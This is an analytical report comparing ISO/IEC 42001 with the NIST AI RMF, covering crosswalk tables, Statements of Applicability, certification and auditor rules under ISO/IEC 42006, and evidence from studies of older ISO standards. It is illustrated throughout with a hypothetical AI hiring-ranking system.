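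ISO/IEC 42001 has a company start from its own risks and then use the controls listed in Annex A as a check, rather than work down the annex and buy or write something for each line. That way, a company should still find its worst risk even if the annex doesn't cover it.

The approval step also makes a named person responsible for a decision that organisations often make by default. If the ranking system still places applicants with foreign qualifications slightly too low after treatment, a manager with the proper authority has to accept that residual risk, so nobody can later claim that the problem went unnoticed.

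### The separate impact assessment

Risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's AI objectives, so Clause 6.1.4 adds a documented AI system impact assessment to identify, evaluate and address a system's possible effects on individuals, groups and societies. This assessment covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, and considers where people will use the system and the laws that apply there.

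The risk assessment and the impact assessment can reach very different conclusions. Few rejected applicants learn why an employer turned them down, so few will complain and fewer will sue. A risk assessor who thought mainly about the firm might therefore call unfair rejection a minor risk. The impact assessment starts with the applicant, who has lost a wage, perhaps for the fifth time that month because several local employers use the same software. The organisation must take the result of the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment, which should raise its estimate of the consequences.

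Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 is broader: every organisation that claims conformity must have a process for such assessments. However, the guidance in Annex B lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed, using factors such as the importance of the system's purpose, its complexity and the sensitivity of its data. A spelling checker for internal memos would need much less assessment than a system that helps decide who gets a job.

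ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005, is a 39-page guidance standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, what to document, and how to connect the results to risk management and the management system. It deals with benefits as well as harms. For the ranking system, the employer might record that applicants get a reply in two days instead of three weeks, though this benefit goes to different people from those the software misjudges.

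### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls, which Dhiman counts under nine objectives. ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar annex, and security managers will know the routine.

| Area | Controls | An example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Provide a way to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
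| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on society |
| The system's life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep to the intended use |
| Suppliers, partners and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

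Under control A.3.3, an organisation sets up a process for reporting concerns about its role regarding an AI system. For example, a recruiter who suspects that hiring software is marking down older applicants would know whom to tell. The guidance in Annex B includes anonymity or confidentiality, protection from reprisals, and investigators with the power to resolve the matter. Without these safeguards, employees might be afraid to use the process.

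Control A.5.2 sets out the process for the impact assessment. ISOQAR's *Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Controls* (2025), a certification body's workbook, summarises the control in plain English and lists legal status, well-being, human rights and effects on society among the matters to consider. ISOQAR adds that the findings should inform the system's design and that the organisation should revise them when the technology or its use changes. An assessment written a week before launch, after the employer has signed the contract, is too late to change much.

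Control A.6.2.4 concerns verification and validation, which roughly mean checking that a system meets its specification and is fit for its intended use. The organisation must define and document its tests and specify criteria for using them, but it chooses the tests and criteria itself. An employer could satisfy the control with a demanding test of how the system treats different groups, or with a much easier one.

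Annex A is part of the standard's binding text, but an organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls. It lists the controls it needs in a Statement of Applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding controls. CEN reproduces two possible grounds for exclusion: the risk assessment shows the control is unnecessary, or applicable external requirements do not call for it. The organisation can exclude a control altogether or only for particular systems.

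The employer might leave out the control on preparing data for AI development because it bought its ranking software and does not train or adjust models. That would be reasonable as long as it remained true. If the employer later gave the vendor five years of its own hiring records to tune the ranking, it would have to consider how people had selected and labelled those records, and whether old prejudices had affected them. A lack of budget would be a poor reason from the start, since the cost of a control does not show that the risk is absent.

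An organisation may also add controls that are not in Annex A. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists sources of risk in Annex C, including the complexity of the environment, the level of automation, hardware problems and the maturity of the technology. After reading that list, a company using an AI agent that can spend money might decide to impose a daily spending limit. Annex A has no such control, but the company can write its own and include it in the Statement of Applicability.

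### Can a poor system come out of a conforming process?

ISO 9001 covers generally implied requirements, such as buyers' expectation that a life jacket will float. An old joke describes a certified factory that makes life jackets out of concrete, each matching its drawing and with complete paperwork. Taken literally, the joke is unfair, because that factory would be violating the standard.

The joke is harder to dismiss when applied to ISO/IEC 42001, because people agree much less about how a ranking system should treat the people it ranks. In the career-break test described earlier, the average fall was eleven places and the limit was three, so the employer had to act. If the managers had set the limit at fifteen, the system would have passed. They could have documented the criterion, run the test properly, approved the residual risk and filed the results, all in conformity with the standard.

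An auditor could ask how the managers arrived at fifteen and whether the figure was consistent with their policy and impact assessment. If the policy promised equal treatment for carers, they would have trouble answering. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure of its own and, according to its introduction, avoids specific guidance on management processes. It leaves organisations to take their detailed methods from other frameworks and standards and from their own experience.

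The best reply to the criticism is that a conforming organisation must keep checking its system for problems. Its impact assessors should ask what an eleven-place fall means for someone returning to work after caring for a parent. Its internal auditors may discover that recruiters never open applications below rank thirty, which makes the fall much more damaging than the managers had assumed. Senior managers have to consider complaints and monitoring results at their next review. Outside auditors, whose own employers are subject to ISO/IEC 42006, add another check. A firm without these routines could run the same flawed system for years without noticing.

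This reply is convincing if the employer has promised that career breaks will make little difference. An audit can then reveal that they make a large difference, and corrective action should follow. The reply is less convincing if the employer has set itself an easy target. An eleven-place fall is then within the limit, so there may be no nonconformity to correct, and whether anyone changes the limit depends on how seriously the managers take the impact assessment.

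The law can supply part of what is missing. An organisation's AI policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, which for an employer include discrimination law. If a fifteen-place limit permits unlawful discrimination, the managers cannot defend it by saying that they chose and documented it.

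## How much do the two overlap, and where does the mapping between them fail?

When a customer asks an organization that already uses the AI RMF for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the organization will want to know how much of the work it has already done. To find out, it usually consults a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one document to those of another. NIST hosts several. A quick reading of them overstates the overlap between the framework and the standard, making it look almost complete.

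### Who wrote the crosswalks

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists such tables, most of which came from companies, committees and foreign agencies. Four current tables cover ISO/IEC standards on AI. INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, wrote three of those four, two of them through its AI group.

| ISO/IEC standard | Author of the crosswalk | Date | ISO text used | What the author matched |
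|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, AI management system | Microsoft | Undated | Final draft | All 72 subcategories |
| 23894, AI risk management | INCITS/AI | August 2025 | Published text | The four functions |
| 42005, AI impact assessment | INCITS/AI | August 2025 | An earlier draft | The 19 categories |
| 5338 and 5339, AI life cycle and applications | INCITS | April 2024 | Published texts | Life-cycle stages and trustworthy characteristics |

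NIST warns that listing a table does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff check that each table describes the AI RMF accurately, but the listing conditions do not mention whether it must describe the other document accurately. The conditions require the other document to be free online. ISO/IEC 42001 normally is not, so a reader who doubts one of Microsoft's matches may have to buy the standard to check it.

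The use of drafts matters little for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2023) put the final draft to a vote from 6 October to 1 December 2023, just before publication, and every clause number in Microsoft's table also exists in the published text. Using a draft is harder to excuse in the 42005 crosswalk, because ISO/IEC had published the finished standard in May 2025, three months before the date on the table.

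### What the tables match and miss

Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, gives at least one ISO match for every one of the framework's 72 subcategories. In the other direction, all 38 controls appear somewhere in the table, as do 27 of the 32 clauses and subclauses that hold the standard's main requirements. Five never appear:

- 4.2, on the needs and expectations of interested parties
- 6.3, on planning changes to the management system
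- 7.5.1 and 7.5.2, on which documents the system needs and how to create and update them
- 8.1, on planning and controlling operations.

An employer that completed all 72 outcomes and used this table to check off ISO clauses would miss these five clauses. Omitting clause 8.1 could be the most serious, because it requires control over relevant services from outside suppliers, and this employer buys its software. The omission of clause 4.2 looks more like an oversight by Microsoft, since the framework has a whole category on engaging with people outside the development team.

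The table for ISO/IEC 23894, also on NIST's site, is too coarse to count subcategories. INCITS/AI lists one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the framework. This is doubtful, because Measure 1.3 includes consulting affected communities.

In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, INCITS/AI left eight of the 19 categories without a match: the four under Manage, the two on third-party software and data, one on workforce diversity and one on the choice of metrics. The blanks under Manage are surprising, since ISO/IEC 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process for addressing effects as well as identifying and evaluating them. The blanks on third-party software and data also matter to an employer that buys its AI.

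The life-cycle crosswalk has gaps in both directions. In the table that NIST hosts, INCITS found no match for "safe" or "privacy-enhanced" in ISO/IEC 5339's section on trustworthiness, and no match for controllability, predictability or dependability among NIST's seven characteristics. ISO does address privacy and safety in another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards includes both among the objectives an organisation might set for responsible use.

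### Where the overlap is real

Some of the overlap comes from borrowing. NIST adapted part of its account of risk from ISO 31000 and took its definition of residual risk from an ISO guide. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the AI RMF for the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle.

The two documents cover much the same ground on six subjects:

- **Leadership:** senior managers answer for decisions about AI risk.
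- **Context:** the organisation works out what a system is for and where people will use it.
- **Risk assessment:** staff estimate the likelihood and consequences of what could go wrong.
- **Documentation:** they write down what they found and decided.
- **Monitoring:** they keep checking the system after launch.
- **Suppliers:** they deal with risks from software and data that others provide.

Dhiman lists similar areas of overlap and adds human oversight and attention to the whole life cycle. An employer can do most of this work once and use it for both documents.

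### A match is not an equivalence

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), written for people who map cybersecurity and privacy documents, explains that a concept crosswalk supports only a weak conclusion because it records that two items are related without describing how. The paper offers more informative methods, which let a mapper state, for example, that one item is a subset of another, that the two are equal, or that they intersect. It also advises mappers to state the mapping's intended users and what it should help them do. Microsoft's table includes none of this information, so its readers have to compare the texts themselves.

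Five rows show how much the matches vary. The last column compares the texts.

| AI RMF outcome | Microsoft's ISO match | How close the two are |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3: risk tolerance determines how much risk management is needed | Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 | Same subject, but ISO also requires written criteria, a Statement of Applicability and approval of residual risk |
| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility for AI risk | Clauses 5.1, 5.2 and 9.3 | Close, though ISO adds a recorded review at planned intervals |
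| Govern 6.1: policies address third-party risks, including intellectual property | Controls on responsibilities and suppliers | Close, but neither ISO control mentions intellectual property |
| Govern 1.6: the organisation has an inventory of its AI systems | Controls on documenting resources | Weak: the controls cover what a system uses, such as data and computers, and do not require a list of systems |
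| Measure 2.11: the organisation evaluates fairness and bias | Controls on assessing effects on people and society | Partial: fairness is a suggested topic, and the controls do not require a test |

The first row would count as an intersection in Scarfone and colleagues' terms. An employer could achieve Govern 1.3 by deciding that its hiring software deserves close attention, without producing any of the ISO records in the last column.

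For 34 of the 72 NIST outcomes, including those on fairness, privacy, security and retiring a system, Microsoft found matching controls only in the annexes. It cites these controls by their numbers in Annex B, where the wording is mostly "should", although Annex A has a "shall" version of each. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion, so a certified company may have left out one that Microsoft matched to a NIST outcome. A customer would have to read the company's Statement of Applicability to find out.

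Some of the paired activities address different things. Microsoft pairs Measure 4.2, in which experts help confirm that an AI system performs as intended, with the ISO clause on internal audit, but an internal audit examines the management system. If staff had followed their procedures, the audit could go well even though the AI system performed badly. Microsoft also pairs the response to a previously unknown risk with ISO's clause on nonconformity, but a new risk can appear without anyone having broken a requirement.

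Microsoft's table also contains plain mistakes. It matches the documentation of test sets partly to a control on telling users about incidents, and in one row it gives the AI policy control the title "Customers". It matches the retirement of AI systems to a control on operation and monitoring whose text does not cover retirement. The table is useful as an index, but it is not proof that following one document satisfies the other.

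### Dhiman's three differences

Dhiman argues that better tables would not solve the whole problem, because no mapping can remove some of the differences between the documents. The paper compares the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and finds that they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they conceive of risk.

Neither self-declared alignment with the AI RMF nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate amounts to compliance with a law. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance.

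The second difference explains the mismatched audit. According to Dhiman, the AI RMF is organised around managing risk over a system's life, while ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation's management system. The same work may therefore have to appear twice, as a rule for the whole organisation and as a record about a particular system. For example, the rule could be a policy that every hiring system must have a fairness test, and the record would be the test of the hiring software. This is why matches are many-to-many and seldom fit in a single row.

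The third difference Dhiman draws is between NIST's contextual, measured risk and ISO's organisational risk. It is much less convincing when applied to these two documents alone, because risk assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 also cover consequences for individuals and societies. The contrast with the AI Act is sharper, since the Act classes many systems as high-risk because their purpose is on a list. Dhiman sensibly recommends keeping both a legal classification and a measured risk, because a low measurement does not remove a legal duty.

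Dhiman's paper is conceptual, based on a reading of the documents and related literature, and Dhiman acknowledges that no field study or experiment has yet validated the proposed taxonomy. One of its worked examples, a credit-scoring system, includes bias evaluations among the records that could serve all three instruments, but gives no test results. It therefore doesn't address the hardest question, which is how to respond when an evaluation produces a poor result.

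### A CV-screening tool under both documents

Suppose the employer is considering a tool that reads CVs and selects applicants for interview. In a trial on 2,000 past applications, the tool selects 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 210 of the 1,000 in group B:

selection ratio = 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

An applicant from group B has 70% of the chance of an interview that an applicant from group A has.

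Under Map, the staff record the tool's purpose, who it could harm, which parts came from the vendor and how recruiters will oversee it. They also document the employer's risk tolerance, which might include a minimum selection ratio. Under Measure, they choose metrics, describe the test data and report the two selection rates. They also note what they could not measure, such as how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

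NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty, which depends on the size of the trial. With only 100 applicants in each group, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 in each, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

Under Manage, the employer decides whether to go ahead and how to respond to the gap. It documents the residual risk, plans how to monitor the tool and handle appeals, and makes someone responsible for switching it off.

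For ISO/IEC 42001, the employer documents its management system as well as the tool: a scope, an AI policy, objectives, risk criteria, the risk and impact assessments, a Statement of Applicability, an approved treatment plan, and the results of monitoring, audits and reviews.

Many of these records can serve both documents, with some care over their content:

| Record | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Can one record serve both? |
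|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting of the tool | Map 1.1 | Clause 4.1 | Yes |
| Minimum selection ratio | Map 1.5 | Clause 6.1.1 | Yes, as one of the risk criteria |
| Effects on applicants | Map 5.1 | Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 | Yes, if it also covers foreseeable misuse |
| Test report with both selection rates | Measure 2.1 and 2.11 | Clause 9.1 and control A.6.2.4 | Yes |
| Decision to proceed and residual risk | Manage 1.1 and 1.4 | Clause 6.1.3 | Yes, if the designated manager approves it |
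| Way for applicants to complain | Measure 3.3 | Control A.8.3 | Partly: NIST includes appeals against a result, ISO only reports of harm |
| Risks that the employer will not or cannot measure | Measure 1.1 | No specific record | It serves NIST |
| Statement of Applicability | No counterpart | Clause 6.1.3 | It serves ISO |
| Internal audit of the management system | No direct counterpart | Clause 9.2 | It serves ISO |

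The test report shows why an employer should not infer one kind of alignment from the other. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an impact assessor could write that the tool may disadvantage group B and that recruiters will watch for this. That might satisfy the controls that Microsoft matched to Measure 2.11, even though nobody had calculated the ratio. Conversely, an employer with an excellent fairness test but no internal audit would not conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

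Even with all these records, the employer still has to decide what the result means. The vendor could describe the same trial as a gap of nine percentage points. It could also say that the tool rejects group B only 1.13 times as often as group A (79% versus 70%). All three descriptions are correct, and neither document specifies which one the employer should use.

Whether the tool counts as fair can depend on the definition of fairness. Suppose that 400 applicants in group A and 280 in group B were qualified for the job, and that the tool selected three-quarters of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. That would produce exactly the trial's figures. The tool would be fair by one common definition, because qualified applicants in both groups would have the same chance of selection, although group B would still get fewer interviews. The employer should also ask how it decided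 who was qualified, because bias in that decision would make the tool look fairer than it is.

ISO's guidance on monitoring gives the F1 score as an example of a metric an organisation might choose. The score combines the share of a system's selections that are correct with the share of suitable cases it finds. In the example above, it would be 0.86 for both groups, so an employer that monitored only F1 would miss the difference in interviews.

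Whether 0.70 is acceptable depends on the minimum ratio an employer sets. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement. In its guidance on data quality, ISO/IEC 42001 advises organisations to adjust data and models until fairness is "acceptable for the use case", without defining acceptable. An employer with a minimum of 0.80 would reject the result, while one with a minimum of 0.65 would accept it.

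Both documents encourage a comparison with the human process. If the employer's recruiters had produced a ratio of 0.60, the tool's 0.70 would be an improvement but could still be unfair to group B. Discrimination law may narrow the choice. Where the law leaves it open, the managers have to decide, preferably before they see the result, and be able to defend their decision.

### Using the framework inside a management system

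ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF work well together if they are used for different purposes. Dhiman suggests starting with ISO/IEC 42001 as the overall structure and adopting NIST's functions as the risk method. Both publishers allow this. ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations draw on "generally accepted frameworks" for processes such as risk management, and NIST says organisations may use the AI RMF alongside other guidance.

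The employer could begin by writing Map and Measure into its risk assessment procedure under Clause 6.1.2, and Manage into its risk treatment procedure under Clause 6.1.3. It would need to add scales for likelihood and harm, because ISO requires repeated assessments to give comparable results and NIST does not supply a standard scale. The target profile can provide objectives for Clause 6.2, but it must be specific enough for the employer to plan who will pursue each objective, with what resources, by when, and how it will evaluate the results, as ISO requires.

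Some NIST outcomes have only a weak match in ISO/IEC 42001, such as the inventory of AI systems and the fairness test. An organisation can turn these voluntary outcomes into auditable commitments by writing its own controls for them and adding those controls to its Statement of Applicability. Clause 8.1 requires it to implement the operational controls, and internal auditors have to check the management system against the organisation's own requirements as well as ISO's.

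The wording has to change for this to work. "Fairness and bias are evaluated" leaves an auditor little to test. The employer might replace it with this:

> The recruitment analyst shall calculate selection rates by sex and age group every six months and report any ratio below 0.80 to the head of recruitment within ten days.

An auditor can ask for the last two calculations and the dates of any reports. If the analyst skipped one, that is a nonconformity, and the employer has to correct it and consider why it happened. If the analyst reported a ratio of 0.70, the head of recruitment has to deal with it under the treatment procedure.

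Every outcome that the employer turns into a requirement is another one it can fail to meet, so it would do better to start with the few that address its most serious risks than to adopt all 72 at once. A small firm that doesn't need a certificate can instead use the AI RMF as its main guide and add a few ISO practices, such as written risk criteria and a named person who must approve residual risk.

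The employer should also record which edition of the AI RMF it used, since the crosswalks all refer to version 1.0. NIST is working on a revision that is meant to remove references to climate change and misinformation, among other subjects. The published text of ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and its guidance includes misinformation among possible effects on society. The revision could therefore leave some ISO text without a NIST counterpart. An employer can keep the outcomes it needs, whatever NIST removes, by writing them into its own procedures.

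## What does an ISO certificate show that self-declared use of a framework does not?

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that outside auditors examined an organisation's AI management system and found that it met the standard's requirements. When a company says that it uses the AI RMF, customers have no evidence beyond its own statement. The certificate is better evidence, but it covers only the organisation's routines within a stated scope and does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe.

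### The chain behind a certificate

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS, assess one another under an international recognition arrangement, so a certificate backed by one of them should carry weight in other countries. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement until the forum closed on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI) runs it now.

Each accreditation body then assesses certification companies one standard at a time, so a company's accreditation for quality systems does not automatically extend to AI. BSI (2026), the British standards body, whose group also sells audits, announced in March 2026 that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. It already had accreditation from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. BSI presents the combination as a world first, but one accreditation should be enough for most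 customers if the recognition arrangement works as intended.

Suppose the employer that ranks job applicants with AI wants a certificate. It chooses a certification company, agrees a scope and pays for an audit in two stages, which KPMG calls a documentation audit and an implementation audit. In the first stage, the auditors read the employer's AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessments and Statement of Applicability. They also check that the employer has audited itself and held a management review. In the second, they visit, interview staff and examine samples of records. If the employer's procedure requires a recruiter to read every application that the system would reject, the auditors might pick twenty rejected applications from March, ask for the logs and find that nobody opened nine of them.

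That is a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for companies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. This one would probably be major, because an important control is documented but mostly not carried out. The employer would have to correct the fault and remove its cause, and the certifier would have to verify this before issuing a certificate. For a minor fault, the certifier only has to accept a plan for fixing it, so a company can be certified while it still has known minor faults.

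Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, and auditors return at least once a year to check on earlier faults, complaints, internal audits and recent changes. These surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but a fuller audit is required before renewal. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope, if the organization stops meeting the standard's requirements.

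### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system and contains nothing specific to AI. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 to add AI-specific requirements for certifiers in July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. The earliest certificates therefore rest only on the general rules. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a description of the British edition, says special competence criteria are needed because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier's staff and procedures are good enough.

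To limit conflicts of interest, the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bars certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on risk management, or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. A certifier also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. Its staff may still teach public courses from generic material. During an audit, they may point out where a client could improve, as long as they do not recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell the employer that its bias testing seems insufficient, but not which test to buy.

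The certifier also has to set competence criteria for the people who plan an audit, carry it out, or review the report and decide on certification. These criteria include knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business, which a team can cover between them. The employer's audit team would need to understand both language-processing software and recruitment, so auditors who had worked only on image recognition for factories would need help.

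ISO specifies which subjects certifiers' criteria must cover, but certifiers decide how much knowledge is enough, much as an employer using ISO/IEC 42001 decides what risk is acceptable. The accreditation body is supposed to catch a certifier that sets its criteria too low.

ISO also sets rules for how long an audit takes. The certifier starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many procedures and records an auditor must examine, but a poor one to how much harm an organisation can do, since three employees can run a system that ranks a hundred thousand applicants. How well the adjustments correct for this will depend on how certifiers apply them.

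Finally, certifiers need insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportional to their clients' turnover. This cover relates to a client's organisational failures under ISO/IEC 42001 and, as ISO notes, is not product liability cover, so it is not a guarantee for applicants whom the ranking system treats badly.

ISO treats the certification of AI products as separate from the certification of management systems. According to ISO's introduction to the published text, a product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate testing. The certificate would then be one input to a judgement about the product.

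### What AI companies' certificates cover

Every certificate has a scope, which identifies the activities, sites and systems the auditors considered. Companies tend to display the scope less prominently than the certificate.

When Amazon Web Services announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an office assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Rekognition, its image analysis service, which can compare faces, was not on the list at that point, so a customer using it could not have relied on the announcement. An employer that uses Bedrock to build its own tool for ranking job applicants does not inherit Amazon's certificate either, because Amazon's auditors never examined how the employer recruits.

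Snode Technologies, a South African company that sells AI-led cyber defence, announced its certification in *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026). The certifier, SanCert, assessed the company's AI management system. Snode describes the standard as a framework for running AI systems responsibly, "ensuring they are ethical, transparent, compliant and continuously monitored". An audit of a management system cannot ensure all of that. The certificate is also not evidence of how many attacks the software catches or how often it raises false alarms, which a customer would need to know.

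Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man, sells AI and workforce management software. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that the group passed a combined audit for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 with no nonconformities, which means the auditors found no departure from the requirements in what they examined. Dynascale is the parent of two other businesses, ScaleMind AI and Dynamic HR, so an employer buying from either should check that the certification's scope includes that business and the product it wants. The employer should then ask how the product treats different groups of people.

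The software company Genesys is more careful, saying in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certification shows a company applies the standard's principles and controls. A customer would still need the Statement of Applicability to see which controls the company applies.

### Counting and checking certificates

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, published in October 2026, is the first edition of the official annual survey to cover ISO/IEC 42001, but its headline figures do not give a separate number of certificates for that standard. The survey found more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (safety at work). ISO/IEC 42001 accounts for only part of the remaining 330,000 or so.

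Even an exact figure would need careful interpretation. ISO (2017) warned in an earlier edition of its survey that totals rise and fall with the number of certifiers taking part. The survey also leaves out certificates without recognised accreditation, though a buyer may well encounter them. IAF (2024) admitted that audits without proper oversight "appear 'On the surface' like all others", and that some organisations unknowingly pay for them.

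According to IAF (2021), buyers can validate individual accredited certificates in CertSearch, an online database. But a missing entry does not prove that a claim is false. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, argues in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that certifiers need a client's written consent to send certificate data to the database. A buyer can instead ask the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires to confirm a certificate's validity and scope on request, with exceptions for cases such as security.

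### What self-declared use of the AI RMF can show

NIST has no comparable system for the AI RMF. It does not approve auditors, keep a register of users or investigate claims of alignment. A company can hire an outside reviewer, and the review may be useful, but reviewers can apply different criteria for passing, and no accreditation body checks them against a scheme that NIST recognises.

| A buyer's question | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Self-declared use of the AI RMF |
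|---|---|---|
| Who checked? | Outside auditors, whose employer has accreditation | The company itself |
| What did they check against? | The standard's requirements, within the stated scope | The outcomes that the company selected |
| How often do they check again? | At least once a year | Whenever the company decides |
| What happens after a serious failure? | The company corrects it or can lose the certificate | Nothing, as far as NIST is concerned |
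| How did a particular system perform in tests? | The certificate does not contain this | The company may publish it |

The last row can matter most. A vendor without a certificate might publish its test method, the selection rates for men and women, and the two times it delayed a release because of those rates, while a certified competitor might publish only its certificate. The first vendor's customers would know more about the product, though they would have to trust the vendor's figures or test the product themselves.

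An ISO certificate has an advantage over self-declaration because an outside body has checked the company against fixed requirements. A company that declares its own conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 without that check is asking to be taken at its word, just like one that declares its alignment with the AI RMF.

### What research on older standards found

None of this proves that certification makes a company behave better. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are old enough for researchers to have studied the question, and the results are moderately encouraging.

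Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became slightly more likely to report no injuries eligible for workers' compensation, though total injury costs did not change. These outcomes matter to owners and employees, but they do not measure product quality, let alone harm to outsiders.

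Pollution is a closer parallel to AI harm because much of the damage falls on people other than the polluter and its customers. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined more than 3,000 US facilities classed as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited means of monitoring and punishing its users, so the finding is some evidence that even a fairly lenient scheme can help.

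Both studies had to deal with selection. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and the well-run ones may be keener to do so. Imagine 100 AI vendors, of which 50 are careful and 50 careless. Each year, 10% of the careful vendors and 30% of the careless ones have a serious incident. Forty careful vendors and ten careless ones get certificates, which have no effect on anyone's behaviour:

- incident rate with a certificate = (40 × 10% + 10 × 30%) ÷ 50 = 14%
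- incident rate without one = (10 × 10% + 40 × 30%) ÷ 50 = 26%

Certification has prevented no incidents, but it appears to have nearly halved them. Levine and Toffel addressed this problem by matching companies. Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's history of emissions and compliance, and also modelled the decision to join. These methods help, but researchers can only match companies on characteristics they have recorded. If a new manager both seeks the certificate and improves the factory, researchers may attribute the manager's improvements to the certificate.

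Selection is less of a problem for a buyer. In the example, a vendor with a certificate is less likely to have an incident, so the certificate helps buyers choose between vendors even though getting certified did not reduce incidents. If a government required every vendor to get a certificate, incidents would not fall. The ten careful vendors without certificates would have as many incidents as before, the forty careless ones would buy certificates too, and buyers could no longer use certificates to tell the two groups apart.

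An average can also hide large differences between certified firms. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities varied in how thoroughly they implemented ISO 14001 after certification. Those that implemented it poorly had worse environmental performance than those that implemented it well, although both held the same certificate. This supports the complaint about paper compliance, but it also suggests that the standard's routines do some good where people follow them.

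### No outcome studies for AI

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification or use of the AI RMF reduces harm, so the evidence does not support claims that either one makes AI safer.

One reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, and few certificates have run their full term. Another is the lack of comparable data. US factories report emissions to regulators, so Potoski and Prakash had figures for both certified and uncertified facilities, but employers do not routinely report how their software ranks applicants with foreign qualifications. Public reports of AI incidents are a poor substitute, because a certified company has procedures for finding and recording problems and might therefore appear to have more of them.

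A better study would run the same tests on many vendors' products before and after some of the vendors sought certification. For hiring software, researchers could submit identical sets of fictitious CVs each year and compare how the selection ratios changed. A study of the AI RMF would be even harder, because without certificates there is no obvious way to tell serious users from those that merely mention the framework.

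### Auditors' fees and paper compliance

One criticism of certification that the evidence from older standards does not rule out is that the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how serious this can be. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) left some plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely, and the plants then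 polluted less. Because several rules changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

Under accreditation and the rules in ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier cannot audit a management system it designed, and it risks losing its accreditation if it issues certificates carelessly. These safeguards help, but the employer still chooses and pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. The main conflict of interest therefore remains, though supervision is meant to limit it. The Gujarat results suggest that randomly assigning auditors and rechecking their work would be worth trying for AI audits, at least where a law relies on those audits.

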